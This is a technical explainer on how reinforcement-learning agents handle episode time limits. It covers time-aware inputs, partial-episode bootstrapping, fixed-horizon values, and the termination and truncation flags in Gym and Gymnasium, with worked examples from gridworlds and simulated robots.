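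Monte Carlo methods still can't distinguish between visits to the same cell with different amounts of time left. In the third cell, the average of 14.3 favors setting out, but the agent should do so only with three steps left. This causes no trouble in the gridworld, because an agent that waits in the fourth cell never arrives late in the third, but it would if something could push the agent there late in an episode. Monte Carlo methods fail on the Last Moment problem for the same reason. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) notes that Q-learning with an incomplete state also produces one rule for all times.

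An agent can thus fail because its input is too poor for a good policy, or because the poor input spoils its learning. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, measures the two effects separately in a control problem without a time limit. The agent has to keep a moving quantity near zero but can't see a second quantity that pushes on the first. The best policy using only what the agent can see incurs a 10.4% higher penalty than the best one using all the information available over time. A standard *actor-critic* algorithm, in which a critic estimates values and an actor uses them to improve the policy, moves toward a policy whose penalty is a further 35% higher. The critic wrongly attributes the effects of the hidden quantity to the visible one, and overstates about fifteenfold how sharply the penalty rises as the visible quantity moves away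 from zero.

Gözel also started six training runs at the best available policy, and all six drifted away from it, much as the gridworld agent would give up waiting. Looking further ahead before bootstrapping solved the problem. Giving the agent a memory of past observations did not, though Gözel doesn't claim that memory fails in general. Gözel measured the gap in one simple system, so its size is weak evidence of how large it would be elsewhere.

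*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) has an even simpler example. One door leads to a dark room with a treasure, and another leads to a dark room with a tiger. For an agent that always enters, bootstrapping gives the two doors the same value because the rooms behind them look alike. Here too, the agent's last observation is enough to choose the best action, so only the values are wrong.

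### Measurements in current algorithms

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the difference between termination and truncation "the most consequential implementation detail" in reinforcement learning. Recent experiments support the claim that the difference matters, but not that it matters more than any other implementation detail.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked why Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that reuses past experience, had done worse than PPO at training walking robots in large parallel simulations. They attribute this to badly scaled exploration, slow spread of reward information, and timeouts that the software treated as failures. The algorithm matched PPO on their tasks once they addressed all three problems, so this result alone doesn't show how much the timeouts contributed.

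*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* separately measures the effect of one correction, running episodes past their nominal limit. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, this reduced the number of steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%, a useful saving but smaller than the 22.1% from changing the neural network's design.

In both experiments, the time limit is only a convenience, and the algorithm wrongly treats the future beyond it as worthless. In the gridworld with a real deadline, the agent instead overvalues distant cells because it counts rewards that it can't collect in time.

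### When a hidden clock does little harm

The gridworld formula helps show why agents without a clock often perform reasonably well. If only one update in 100 comes from the last step of an episode, instead of one in three, the estimate for the fourth cell is 43.2. The correct value is 44.6 whenever at least four steps remain, so the agent is nearly right except at the very end. Pardo and colleagues give Atari games, which had a five-minute limit, as an example of such rare timeouts.

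A test on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, gave a similar result. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) adjusts how PPO evaluates actions to account for the end of the episode. Adjusting for the distant, fixed limit of 1,000 steps made little difference, but adjusting for the step at which each episode actually ended made learning substantially faster. The paper tentatively attributes the faster learning to less noisy estimates near the end of the episode.

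An agent may also be able to work out the time from clues, such as a robot's distance from the start, or from memory of earlier observations. A gridworld agent that remembered its last two steps could work out how many it had left. Pardo and colleagues accept that memory can help somewhat, but they consider it much simpler to give the agent the remaining time, which also makes the learned policy easier to diagnose.

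Strong discounting limits the damage because less of each cell's value carries over to its neighbours. With γ = 0.4 in the gridworld, the estimates at one to four moves from the 50-point goal are 49, 12.1, 2.2 and −0.4, and the agent now correctly waits in the fourth cell. But discounting also changes which goal the agent prefers. If it stands one move from the 20-point goal and two from the 50-point goal, the nearer goal is worth 19 and the further one 18.6, so the agent takes the 20 points even with a visible clock and plenty of time.

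## Simulated robots that can see the remaining time

The time-aware agent in the gridworld kept a separate table of values for each number of steps left. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a table can't list every combination, and a neural network estimates the values instead. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time, scaled to between −1 and 1, to the network's input. In tests on 19 simulated control tasks, this made learning steadier and often raised the score. One-legged robots that received the remaining time also learned to throw themselves forward just before the limit.

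### One more number in the input

If an episode lasts T steps and the agent has taken t of them, one way to scale the remaining time is

c = 2(T − t)/T − 1

The scaled clock, c, is 1 at the start of an episode, 0 halfway through and −1 at the time limit. The network receives c together with the joint angles and speeds, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Scaling keeps the clock in roughly the same range as the other inputs, since a raw count of 1,000 next to joint angles of about 1 could dominate the network's calculations.

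A network uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns about balancing with 700 steps left also applies with 699. This avoids much of the repeated learning that Harada objected to, but sharing weights may make the last few steps harder to learn. With T = 1,000, one step changes c by only 0.002, and the last ten steps take up 1% of the clock's range. If the best action changes abruptly there, the network's output has to change sharply in response to a tiny change in one input.

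As in the Last Moment problem, elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies. If some episodes last 50 steps and others 1,000, an agent at step 40 may have 10 steps left or 960, which is why Pardo and colleagues chose remaining time. Varying limits also complicate the scaling. With the formula above, c = 0 means 25 steps left in the short episodes and 500 in the long ones, so a designer should divide by the same number in every episode.

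Software libraries offer clocks that count up or down. By default, the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium leaves the time limit out of what the agent observes, but a user can add a clock with a wrapper, a piece of code placed around the environment. The wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* supplies the number of steps taken, either raw or scaled from 0 to 1. SB3 Contrib, an add-on to a popular library of learning algorithms, has a wrapper whose clock falls from 1 to 0 (*Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*).

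### Nineteen tasks with and without the clock

The 19 tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They include balancing a pole on a cart (the inverted pendulum), moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), and making one-legged, two-legged and humanoid robots travel forward. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps in Reacher and 1,000 in the other tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO with and without the clock, using ten random seeds and discount factors of 0.99 and 1. They used the settings from PPO's original developers rather than tuning them to favour the clock.

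With γ = 0.99, agents with and without a clock often improved at the same pace at first. On tasks such as the two-legged Walker and the Humanoid, the agent without a clock then levelled off while the time-aware agent kept improving. As agents learn to stay up, more of their episodes reach the time limit, and an agent without a clock starts to get very different returns from states that look alike.

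With γ = 1, the agent without a clock often did much worse, its training diverging instead of levelling off. The inverted pendulum helps explain the difference. The agent earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up, so the correct value for a skilled agent depends only on the steps left:

| Steps left | Correct value, γ = 0.99 | Correct value, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 500 |
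| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

The time-aware agent quickly learned to predict this decline accurately. An upright pole looks the same at step 10 and step 990, so the agent that couldn't see the time could only learn a constant, and it learned that slowly.

At γ = 0.99, a constant can be a fair estimate. The correct values average 90 over a full episode, and a constant estimate of 90 stays within 10 points of them until the last 160 steps. At γ = 1, the correct values average about 500, and a constant estimate of 500 is off by more than 100 points for four fifths of the episode.

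Bootstrapping makes the constant worse. One-step bootstrapping uses the next state's estimate in 999 of every 1,000 updates, so the constant v settles where v = 1 + 0.999γv. That gives 91 with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 with γ = 1, so without discounting the agent predicts a full episode's reward even on the last step. Errors in the estimate also take about eleven times as many updates to die away at γ = 1, because each update carries over 99.9% of the error, compared with 98.9% at γ = 0.99. PPO mixes short and long lookaheads, which would put its constant between 500 and 1,000 at γ = 1.

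Pardo and colleagues likewise attribute the divergence mainly to the larger conflicts between undiscounted returns. Their results are strong evidence that PPO needs to see the remaining time when it is trained without discounting. At the more common discount factor of 0.99, the benefit is smaller and varies by task, and the comparison covers only PPO.

### The Hopper's photo finish

The Hopper is a one-legged simulated robot. It earns reward for forward speed and a bonus for each step it stays up, and the episode ends early if it drops below a height of 0.7 metres. Pardo and colleagues trained it with a limit of 300 steps. The time-aware version hopped forward efficiently for most of the run, then launched itself forward shortly before the limit to gain extra distance. They call this a "photo finish", after runners who throw themselves at the line. The robot would generally have fallen if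 the simulation had continued.

Suppose, for illustration, that hopping earns 3 points per step, and that such a dive lasts 20 steps, earns 10 points more than hopping would over those steps, and ends in a fall. If the robot dives with 20 steps left, it gains 10 points and hits the ground as the episode stops. If it dives one step earlier, it loses a step of hopping and gains only 7. A dive with 23 steps left still gains 1 point, but one with 24 left loses 2. The robot should therefore hop until 20 steps remain and then dive.

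In a task without an end, the same dive is a bad mistake at any time. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever earns a discounted total of 300 points. A robot that falls in 20 steps loses about 245 of those points and gains less than 10 from the dive.

Whether the dive is a success depends on what the designer wanted. If the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, the dive is better than steady hopping. If the task is to learn to hop, the robot has learned to fall over at step 300 instead, but it would still score higher than a robot that keeps its balance on a test that also stops at step 300. Partial-episode bootstrapping suits the second task and can train a Hopper to keep moving.

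With γ = 1, the Hopper without a clock learned to stay in place instead of diving, which earned it at least the bonus for remaining upright. It neither covered the distance nor learned to hop, though an observer might consider it the safer robot. At 1 point per step, standing still for 300 steps earns 300 points, while the hopping robot in the example earns 900. Unlike the idle agent in the gridworld, which had correctly learned that no goal was within reach, the Hopper had no good reason to stay put. Pardo and colleagues describe its training as highly unstable, and standing still is one of the few ways to collect reward reliably when the value estimates are poor.

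### What the clock costs

An agent that can see the remaining time may come to rely on it instead of on observations of its surroundings. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing happens by chance, the best policy can be a list of actions, one for each step. Pardo and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage, because such a list can be easier to learn. But if somebody nudges the robot, the remaining actions may no longer work.

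SB3 Contrib includes a test mode that holds the clock at a constant value to check that the agent hasn't just memorized a sequence. Its description gives the constant as 0, the reading at the end of an episode, but the code sets it to 1, the reading at the start. A robot like the Hopper might dive immediately if the clock were stuck at 0, but a clock stuck at 1 would give it no cue to dive. The test as coded could therefore expose a memorized sequence but miss an end-of-episode effect.

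*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) describes a robot that treats elapsed time as progress on its task. The robot has to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 camera frames, spread evenly over the episode and each marked with its time step. Adding two five-second pauses that changed nothing in the scene cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50. In nearly every failure, the robot pressed the button too early, as though it had been working during the pauses. When Zhang and An kept the frames from the pauses out of its memory, its success rate recovered almost completely.

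This robot learned by imitating demonstrations, without rewards, and it saw elapsed time. The demonstrations have such a steady pace that elapsed time alone gives the correct number of repetitions in 89% of cases, so the robot had little need to learn to count. In a task with a real time limit, a pause uses up some of the available time, and a countdown stays correct. But an agent that has always been halfway through its work when half the time was gone could still make the same mistake.

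Zhang and An trained a version of the robot without time marks, but it still succeeded only 21 times out of 50 with the pauses, because the frames from the pauses took up space in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data did not solve the problem either, and made the robot worse at counting. Organizing the memory by events instead of by time recovered at least half of the lost successes without retraining.

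Another problem arises when the limit changes after training. Suppose the diving Hopper, trained with T = 300, runs for 600 steps. If the designer keeps the old scale, the clock starts at 3, far outside the range the network has seen, and the robot's behaviour there is unpredictable. If the designer rescales the clock to run from 1 to −1 again, the clock runs at half speed. In training, the robot dived at a reading of −0.87, which meant 20 steps were left. That reading now comes with 40 steps left, so the robot dives too early and spends the last 20 steps on the ground.

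Zhang and An observed an effect of this kind when they multiplied the time marks in their robot's memory by a constant and changed nothing else. With a factor of 1.5, successes fell from 47 to 18 out of 50, and the robot pressed the button too early in every failure. With a factor of 0.5, it did too many repetitions. Varying the limit during training should help an agent cope with different limits. Pardo and colleagues say their approach can handle varying limits, but they used a single limit on each of the 19 tasks.

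The network also has more to learn when it can see the clock. Instead of a single number for an upright pole, it must learn how that number changes with the time remaining. The extra learning may not be worthwhile if the limit is so distant that it hardly affects the best action.

### One value function for each horizon

A designer can also have the agent learn a separate value function for each number of future steps, as backward induction does, instead of giving one network the remaining time as an input. Richard Sutton described such a learning method in 1988 but did not test it, because the computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of steps. De Asis and colleagues, including Sutton, revived the idea three decades later, arguing that computers can now update many value functions in parallel.

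They were mainly interested in stability. In ordinary bootstrapping, a value function learns from its own estimates, so errors can compound without limit. In the fixed-horizon method, each value function learns only from the one for a horizon one step shorter, down to the value for 0 steps, which is exactly zero. An error can spread to longer horizons but can't return to the one it came from.

De Asis and colleagues tested the method on LunarLander with a horizon of 64 steps. One network produced all 64 values from shared hidden layers, which kept the extra computation small. Over 30 runs, the fixed-horizon agent improved more steadily than DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. It was also much less sensitive to the discount factor, while DQN diverged at once with γ = 1. Separating the values by horizon made it possible to do without discounting, as it did for PPO with the clock.

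Unlike the time-aware Hopper, this agent did not take the remaining time into account. It always chose actions by their estimated value over the next 64 steps, even when fewer remained, as in receding-horizon control, so being near the limit did not affect its choices. The designer must still choose a good horizon. In a slippery maze where the best policy needs about 62 steps on average, De Asis and colleagues found that a horizon of 8 did poorly, while 16 did considerably better than longer horizons, whose estimates were noisier.

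Looking several steps ahead before bootstrapping reduces computation, at least for predicting the results of a fixed policy. With a horizon of 100 and ten-step lookahead, the algorithm needs 10 value functions instead of 100, and 19 operations per step instead of 100. When the agent is also improving its policy, this saving requires approximations, because the best action may differ between horizons and the algorithm needs the best action for each one.

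Reinke used several value functions to adapt to changing limits. Besides the algorithm with one table per number of steps, he tested one that needs fewer computing resources. It learns with several discount factors at once, so some of its policies favour quick rewards and others distant ones. It also adapted without retraining, but it can miss useful policies. In the test grid, none of its discount factors led to one of the seven goals, even though that goal was the best choice under one of the nine time restrictions. Ordinary Q-learning adapted much more slowly. It could see the elapsed time, but not the remaining time, and it learned each restriction from scratch.

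Separate values for each horizon have since been used mostly for specialized purposes, such as Liu and Jing's subgoals and the explanations of Ruggeri and colleagues. In theoretical work, *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) extends its convergence proofs to fixed horizons. Such proofs usually rely on the discount factor to shrink errors, but with a fixed horizon, each error disappears after passing through at most as many value functions as the horizon has steps.

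Other researchers working on long tasks try to shorten the chain of updates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that one-step bootstrapping struggles with long horizons whatever its settings, because small errors build up from one update to the next. Looking several steps ahead reduces the number of updates, but it also counts the rewards of any bad actions in the recorded data. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks further ahead only while the recorded action seems at least as good as the best alternative it samples. A separate value function for each of 1,000 steps would prevent errors from circulating but would not shorten the chain.

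### Robots that work to a schedule

Recent robot research often uses time as an input, though usually not to correct for a training limit. *Chronos Policy* (2026) gives robots physical time as an input to help them cope with delays between sensing and acting, such as when picking objects from a conveyor belt. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) makes a robot's memory change with measured time. A robot would need this to track how long tea has been steeping, for example. Both papers deal with elapsed time, and neither gives the robot an incentive to ignore what happens after a deadline.

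In *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2025), a robot arm receives a countdown of the remaining time and a second number, the *time ratio*, which sets how fast the countdown runs. At a ratio of 0.5, ten seconds on the countdown last twenty real seconds. The reward includes a penalty for finishing before or after the scheduled time. A person can make the same trained robot work quickly or carefully by changing the time ratio.

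Jia and Chen first trained a robot policy, without a clock, to finish as fast as possible. They found that adding the two inputs to this policy and continuing could make training unstable and destroy the skill. Instead, they trained a new network with the extra inputs to imitate the fast policy, and only then rewarded it for keeping to a schedule.

On the tightest schedule, the arm finished three real-world tasks 18 to 48% faster than a policy trained in the ordinary way. Placing a cube in a box took 3.25 seconds instead of 6.24, partly because the arm slid the cube while grasping it and then almost threw it into the box. But these movements came from the fast policy, which had no clock. The clock let one policy work at different speeds, and in simulation that policy succeeded nearly every time on all the schedules.

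A robot that can see a countdown and is penalized for bad timing can still wait for most of the episode, then rush at the end and finish on time. To prevent this, Jia and Chen limit how much the objects may move during the task, with a stricter limit when the robot has more time. They allow rougher handling when time is short, so the designer has to decide in advance how much roughness to accept for a given deadline.

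## Partial-episode bootstrapping: learning to continue from short episodes

A robot that should keep walking after step 1,000 doesn't need to track time, but its trainers still want short episodes. Partial-episode bootstrapping (PEB) lets them stop an episode without teaching the agent that the rewards stop too. It corrects only the update for the last step before a timeout.

### The update at a timeout

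When the agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, PEB sets the target to

y = r, if the task itself ended at s′

y = r + γv(s′), at every other step, including a timeout

At a timeout, the estimate v(s′) stands in for all the rewards the agent would have collected after the cut. Pardo and colleagues justify this by splitting the endless return into two parts. If n steps remain before the limit and the agent will then be in state z, the value of its present state s is

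v(s) = the expected discounted rewards of the next n steps + γⁿ × the expected v(z)

Suppose every step earns 1 point and γ is 0.99. Ten steps before the limit, the discounted rewards up to the limit add up to 9.6, and the bootstrapped value adds 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 90.4. The total is 100, as it is at every other step, so the agent can learn the right value without knowing the time.

In code, the correction replaces one variable. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives a faulty line and a correct one, which amount to:

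faulty: target = reward + gamma × (1 − done) × next_value

correct: target = reward + gamma × (1 − terminated) × next_value

The variable "done" is 1 whenever an episode stops, while "terminated" is 1 only when the task itself has ended.

PPO needs a slightly longer correction. It adjusts the policy according to each action's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than the critic had estimated. The usual formula blends short and long lookaheads. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, writes it with separate flags for the two kinds of ending:

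δ = r + γ(1 − terminated)v(s′) − v(s)

A = δ + γλ(1 − done)A′

Here δ is the surprise at one step, A′ is the advantage at the following step, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later surprises count. Both kinds of ending remove A′, because the next step in the data belongs to another episode, but only a termination also removes v(s′).

Treating a timeout as a fall can make good actions look very bad. If the pole is upright at the timeout, in a state with a value of 100, the correct surprise is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. The faulty version drops the 99, so the surprise becomes 1 − 100 = −99. With λ = 0.95, the action taken ten steps earlier still gets an advantage of −54.

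The critic then lowers its estimates to fit these false endings. With one-step bootstrapping and 300-step episodes, a constant estimate settles at about 75 instead of 100. The last step of each episode then looks 74 points worse than expected, and each of the other 299 steps looks a quarter of a point better. Shorter episodes lower the estimate further. It settles at 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps and at 34 with a limit of 50.

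### The gridworld without a deadline

Pardo and colleagues returned to the Two-Goal Gridworld, with its three-step episodes and random actions, and changed only the update at a timeout. A cell next to the 50-point goal is still worth 49, and each further cell is now worth −1 + 0.99 times the value of the cell before it:

| Moves to the 50-point goal | Timeouts treated as endings | With PEB |
|---|---|---|
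| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 43.1 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 38.9 |

No training episode is long enough to take the agent from the fourth cell to the goal, so the agent learns that cell's value of 44.6 in stages, from episodes that start in different places. It learns the 49 from episodes that start next to the goal, the 47.5 from episodes in which it steps from the second cell to the first, and so on outwards.

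With these values, the agent learns the best policy for a task without a deadline, which is always to go to the larger goal. Suppose it is two moves from the 20-point goal and five from the 50-point goal. If timeouts count as endings, the estimated values of the two routes are 11.5 and 6.9, so the agent goes to the 20-point goal. With PEB, they are 17.8 and 43.1, so it goes to the 50-point goal. Even right beside the smaller goal, it would head for the larger one if that were no more than 23 moves away.

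### Hopping for longer than the training episodes

For the simulated robots, Pardo and colleagues removed the software that reported timeouts as endings and let PPO bootstrap from the last state of each timed-out episode. They trained the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker in episodes of 300 steps, with γ = 0.99 and ten random seeds, and tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. For comparison, they trained standard PPO with the 300-step limit and with the default limit of 1,000. The PEB agents scored significantly higher than standard PPO, and Pardo and colleagues conclude that short training episodes are sufficient.

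These scores are a weaker measure of endurance than the length of the million-step tests suggests. They are discounted sums, and at γ = 0.99 only about 5% of the greatest possible score can come from after step 300. A robot that fell over after 1,000 steps would score practically the same as one still hopping after a million. The curves therefore mainly show that PEB produced better movement in the first few hundred steps.

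The evidence for endurance comes from a separate statement in the paper's introduction, where Pardo and colleagues report that a Hopper trained with PEB in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. That is 5,000 times the length of its training episodes. They do not say how many training runs achieved this.

Hopping suits this because it repeats the same movement. A well-balanced Hopper at step 200 is in much the same position as it was at step 100, so the agent already has plenty of experience of what comes next.

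Their third test has no natural ending. In the Infinite Cube Pusher, a ball pushes a cube around a walled floor. Each time the cube touches a target, the agent earns 1 point and the target moves to a new random place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Pardo and colleagues counted the targets reached in each test episode, without discounting, and the agent with PEB reached far more than standard PPO. Both used the same exploration setting, which had worked best for each.

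The standard agent is at a particular disadvantage in this task because every training episode ends in a timeout, which it treats as a real ending. It also seldom has time to reach a second target, so its estimates include little of the reward from targets it could reach after the first.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020), by another group, reports the same pattern on other robots. Bootstrapping at time limits brought significant improvements, and it mattered most where timeouts were common, as with two simulated robots called Ant and HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes can end only by timeout.

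### Old timeouts in a replay buffer

Many algorithms store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from random samples of them. This makes better use of the data and keeps a neural network from forgetting rare events. But Zhang and Sutton showed in 2017 that a buffer of the wrong size can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues suspected that mishandled timeouts were part of the cause, so they repeated one of the experiments.

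The task is a grid with a fixed start and goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, episodes stop after 200 steps, and the agent takes a random action 10% of the time. It learns by tabular Q-learning with all values starting at 0. In results averaged over 30 random seeds, the standard agent learned more slowly with a larger buffer, as Zhang and Sutton had found. With PEB, the agent learned much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference.

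Each step gives a reward of −1, so treating a timeout as a true ending makes the agent's position look better than it is. Suppose an early episode times out in a cell 50 moves from the goal. Without discounting, the correct value there is −50, but the stored step has a target of −1, the same as for a step into the goal. (The paper's text reports no discounting, while a caption gives γ = 0.99. The stored step is misleading either way.) A small buffer soon drops such steps, but a large one keeps replaying them long after the agent has stopped timing out.

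The result shows that researchers can mistake faulty timeout handling for a weakness of experience replay. It comes from a single small grid, though, and does not show that timeouts explain every problem with large buffers.

A buffer also limits how a programmer can apply PEB. With PPO, one can compute γv(s′) at the timeout and use it at once, because PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Sabatini and colleagues explain that this shortcut fails for Soft Actor-Critic, which may reuse a stored step many times. The critic keeps changing, so a stored estimate goes out of date. The estimate also depends on what the agent would do next, and a stored estimate reflects an old policy instead of the current one.

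They solve this by storing the last state itself, with one flag for timeouts and another for endings of any kind, and recomputing the estimate each time. When the algorithm looks several steps ahead, it stops adding rewards at either a timeout or a fall, but bootstraps from the last state only after a timeout.

### When the agent can only guess

When a time limit cuts an episode off, partial-episode bootstrapping (PEB) estimates the value of future rewards instead of wrongly setting it to zero. The accuracy of this estimate is limited by the agent's experience of what happens after the cutoff, and short episodes that all start from the same state can leave the agent with no such experience.

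Consider a corridor with no rewards, where every episode starts in cell 0 and stops after three steps. The agent can reach cell 3 only on the last step, so it never acts from there. If its neural network initially gives cell 3 a value of 100, bootstrapping gives cells 2, 1 and 0 values of 99, 98 and 97. The agent then goes to cell 3 in every episode, and no update ever corrects the 100. Treating timeouts as endings would be wrong in principle, but here it would give the correct value of 0.

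*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a real case of this. The agents it studies learn from recorded data and practise in short simulated runs. Some states occur only at the end of a run, so the algorithm uses their estimated values but never updates them. In a simple test environment, the agent's performance rose at first. From about the 25th round of training, the agent aimed for states whose values it had overestimated, and after about the 160th its performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge of its reach. When the researchers supplied the correct values for those states, the same procedure produced a successful policy, so the wrong estimates at the end of the runs had caused the collapse.

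Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that PEB needs reliable predictions. They recommend starting episodes in sufficiently varied states, because an agent that always starts in the same state may not have time to explore everything. If some episodes in the corridor began in cell 3, the agent would act from there, receive no reward, and lower its estimate. The gridworld episodes already had varied starts because they began in random cells. The Hopper could do without varied starts because its later states resembled its earlier ones.

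Combining PEB with a clock creates the same problem, though less obviously. The agent sees the reading "no steps left" only when the episode is cut off, so it never acts at that reading and never corrects its estimate there. For a time-unlimited task, leaving the remaining time out of the input is safer.

One can also avoid guessing by letting an episode run on past its nominal limit, as in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*.

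When its value estimates are good, PEB is also useful beyond time limits. Pardo and colleagues point out that it is valid for any stop that is not part of the task. They suggest it could help when an agent is trained to reach a goal from gradually increasing distances. Trainers could end each episode once the agent reaches a state it already knows, and use that state's known value in place of the rest of the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies the same idea to episodes that a person stops.

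### One flag for two endings

An algorithm can use PEB only if the environment reports why an episode stopped. OpenAI Gym, released in 2016 and for years the standard collection of training environments, made the reason easy to miss. After every step it returned an observation, a reward, a flag called "done", and extra information. The flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. If a time limit had ended the episode, Gym recorded that in the extra information as "TimeLimit.truncated".

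The Farama Foundation, which took over Gym's development and continued it as Gymnasium, found that many programs treated every "done" as a true ending. It blames missing documentation. When it checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" on 21 July 2022, only the one by Google's TensorFlow Agents handled both true endings and timeouts correctly. That library's environments return a discount factor at each step instead of using Gym's flag. The factor can be zero after a true ending and stay positive after a timeout.

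Four tutorials are too few to estimate how common the error was, but tutorials spread their mistakes, because beginners copy the code.

Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and every version of Gymnasium has kept them. The developers rejected less disruptive solutions, such as a special "done" carrying the extra information or a discount factor like Google's. Old programs would have kept running with either one, so their authors would have had no reason to correct them. With two flags, the environment returns five items instead of four, so an old program stops with an error and its author has to look at the change.

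Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between termination and truncation in *Gymnasium* with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, it does not matter whether the car would crash just after the line. If it is a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which takes a little longer but is safer.

A program can still misuse the two flags. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives a quick way to update old programs by setting `done` to `terminated or truncated`. This works for deciding when to reset, but if the line that updates the value estimates also uses `done`, the program has the same fault the new flags were meant to remove. The guide therefore recommends handling the two endings separately wherever the program estimates values.

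Gymnasium's standard time limit always reports a truncation, which is wrong for a task with a real deadline. For such a task, the designer has to make the environment itself report a termination. Otherwise, an algorithm that correctly follows the flags will count rewards that the agent can never collect.

Bootstrapping after a true ending is also a serious mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it the most common one-line bug in computing returns. A robot trained this way gets credit for walking on after it has fallen. The book's sample code prevents this with a single "done" flag, and an automatic check confirms that the target equals the immediate reward wherever the flag is set. If a programmer also sets the flag at timeouts, the check still passes, but the program fails to bootstrap there, which is the error PEB corrects.

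### Reading the wrong state after a reset

Even a program with the right flags can bootstrap from the wrong state. Software that runs many copies of an environment at once usually resets each copy automatically when its episode ends. If the reset happens within the same step, that step returns the first observation of the new episode. A program that treats this observation as s′ adds the value of the new episode's first state to the final reward of the old episode.

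The robot in the earlier example earns 3 points per step, and hopping forever is worth 300. If it has lost its balance when the time limit arrives and its state is worth only 10 points, the correct target is 3 + 0.99 × 10 = 12.9. After the reset, the robot is upright again in a state worth 300, so the faulty target is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300, the same as if it had been hopping steadily.

Gymnasium has three ways of handling resets, which Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes with sample code for each:

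| Mode | When the reset happens | Where to find the last observation | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step (the default) | At the following step | In the normal output | Discard the extra step that joins two episodes |
| Same-step | Within the last step | In a separate field, "final_obs" | Fetch it from there |
| Disabled | When the program requests it | In the normal output | Request the reset |

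The extra step in the default mode starts in the last state of one episode and ends in the first state of the next. Storing it would teach the agent that a timeout carries it back to the start. In 2017, White proposed treating separate episodes as one continuing task, with a discount factor that varies between them. Pardo and colleagues stress that with PEB, by contrast, the agent never experiences the jump from one episode to the next.

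Programs often rescale observations before passing them to the network. In version 1.1 of Gymnasium, several of the tools that do this did not support same-step mode, because they would have left the last observation, which that mode stores in a separate field, unprocessed. Towers expected the next release to fix this. Code written for one mode does not work in another because the modes differ in the number of steps per episode.

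Other libraries have adopted similar conventions. *Jaxnasium* (2026) presents a collection of environments that return both flags and keep the last observation in the extra information, so that algorithms can bootstrap from it. It also reports that Gymnax, an earlier collection, has returned separate flags since version 1.0. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old data.

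Software support is still uneven, though. Isaac Lab, a popular robot simulator, returns only the state after the reset by default, so Sabatini and colleagues had to modify it to get the state before it. Zehnder found that the PufferLib 3.0.0 library has a single "dones" flag and no way to pass in a value for the state at a timeout.

### Faults that a learning curve does not show

These mistakes rarely stop a program or prevent an agent from learning. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how easily a researcher would notice them. They trained PPO on four simulated control tasks and corrupted the data passing between the environment and the learning program. The more than 20 kinds of fault included reporting time limits as terminations and replacing an episode's last observation with zeros or an older value.

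When a fault affected no more than 10% of the values it could reach, checking whether performance improved enough during training caught at most one faulty run in ten. Testing the finished policies caught few additional faults. Of 728 faulty runs with normal-looking learning curves, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below those from fault-free runs.

Most faults did little harm to the policy on these tasks. But the figures combine many kinds of fault, most of them unrelated to time limits, and all four tasks give frequent rewards. Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold for rare rewards, long tasks or replay buffers, conditions in which Pardo and colleagues found that PEB mattered a great deal.

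The algorithm came from the Stable-Baselines3 library, which bootstraps from an episode's last observation only at a time limit. Twelve runs with the Hopper confirm that the algorithm handles the two endings differently. In those runs, the corrupted value was the last observation before a fall, and the trained networks were byte-for-byte identical to those from the fault-free runs. The same corruption at a timeout would have entered the update.

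Gou and Lu also list previously unnoticed bugs in published software. In SuperSuit, a library of tools for modifying environments, information from the reset overwrote the last observation, which PEB needs. In Gymnasium 1.3, the statistics for same-step mode left out the first reward and counted one step too few in every episode after an environment's first. Version 1.4 corrected both errors.

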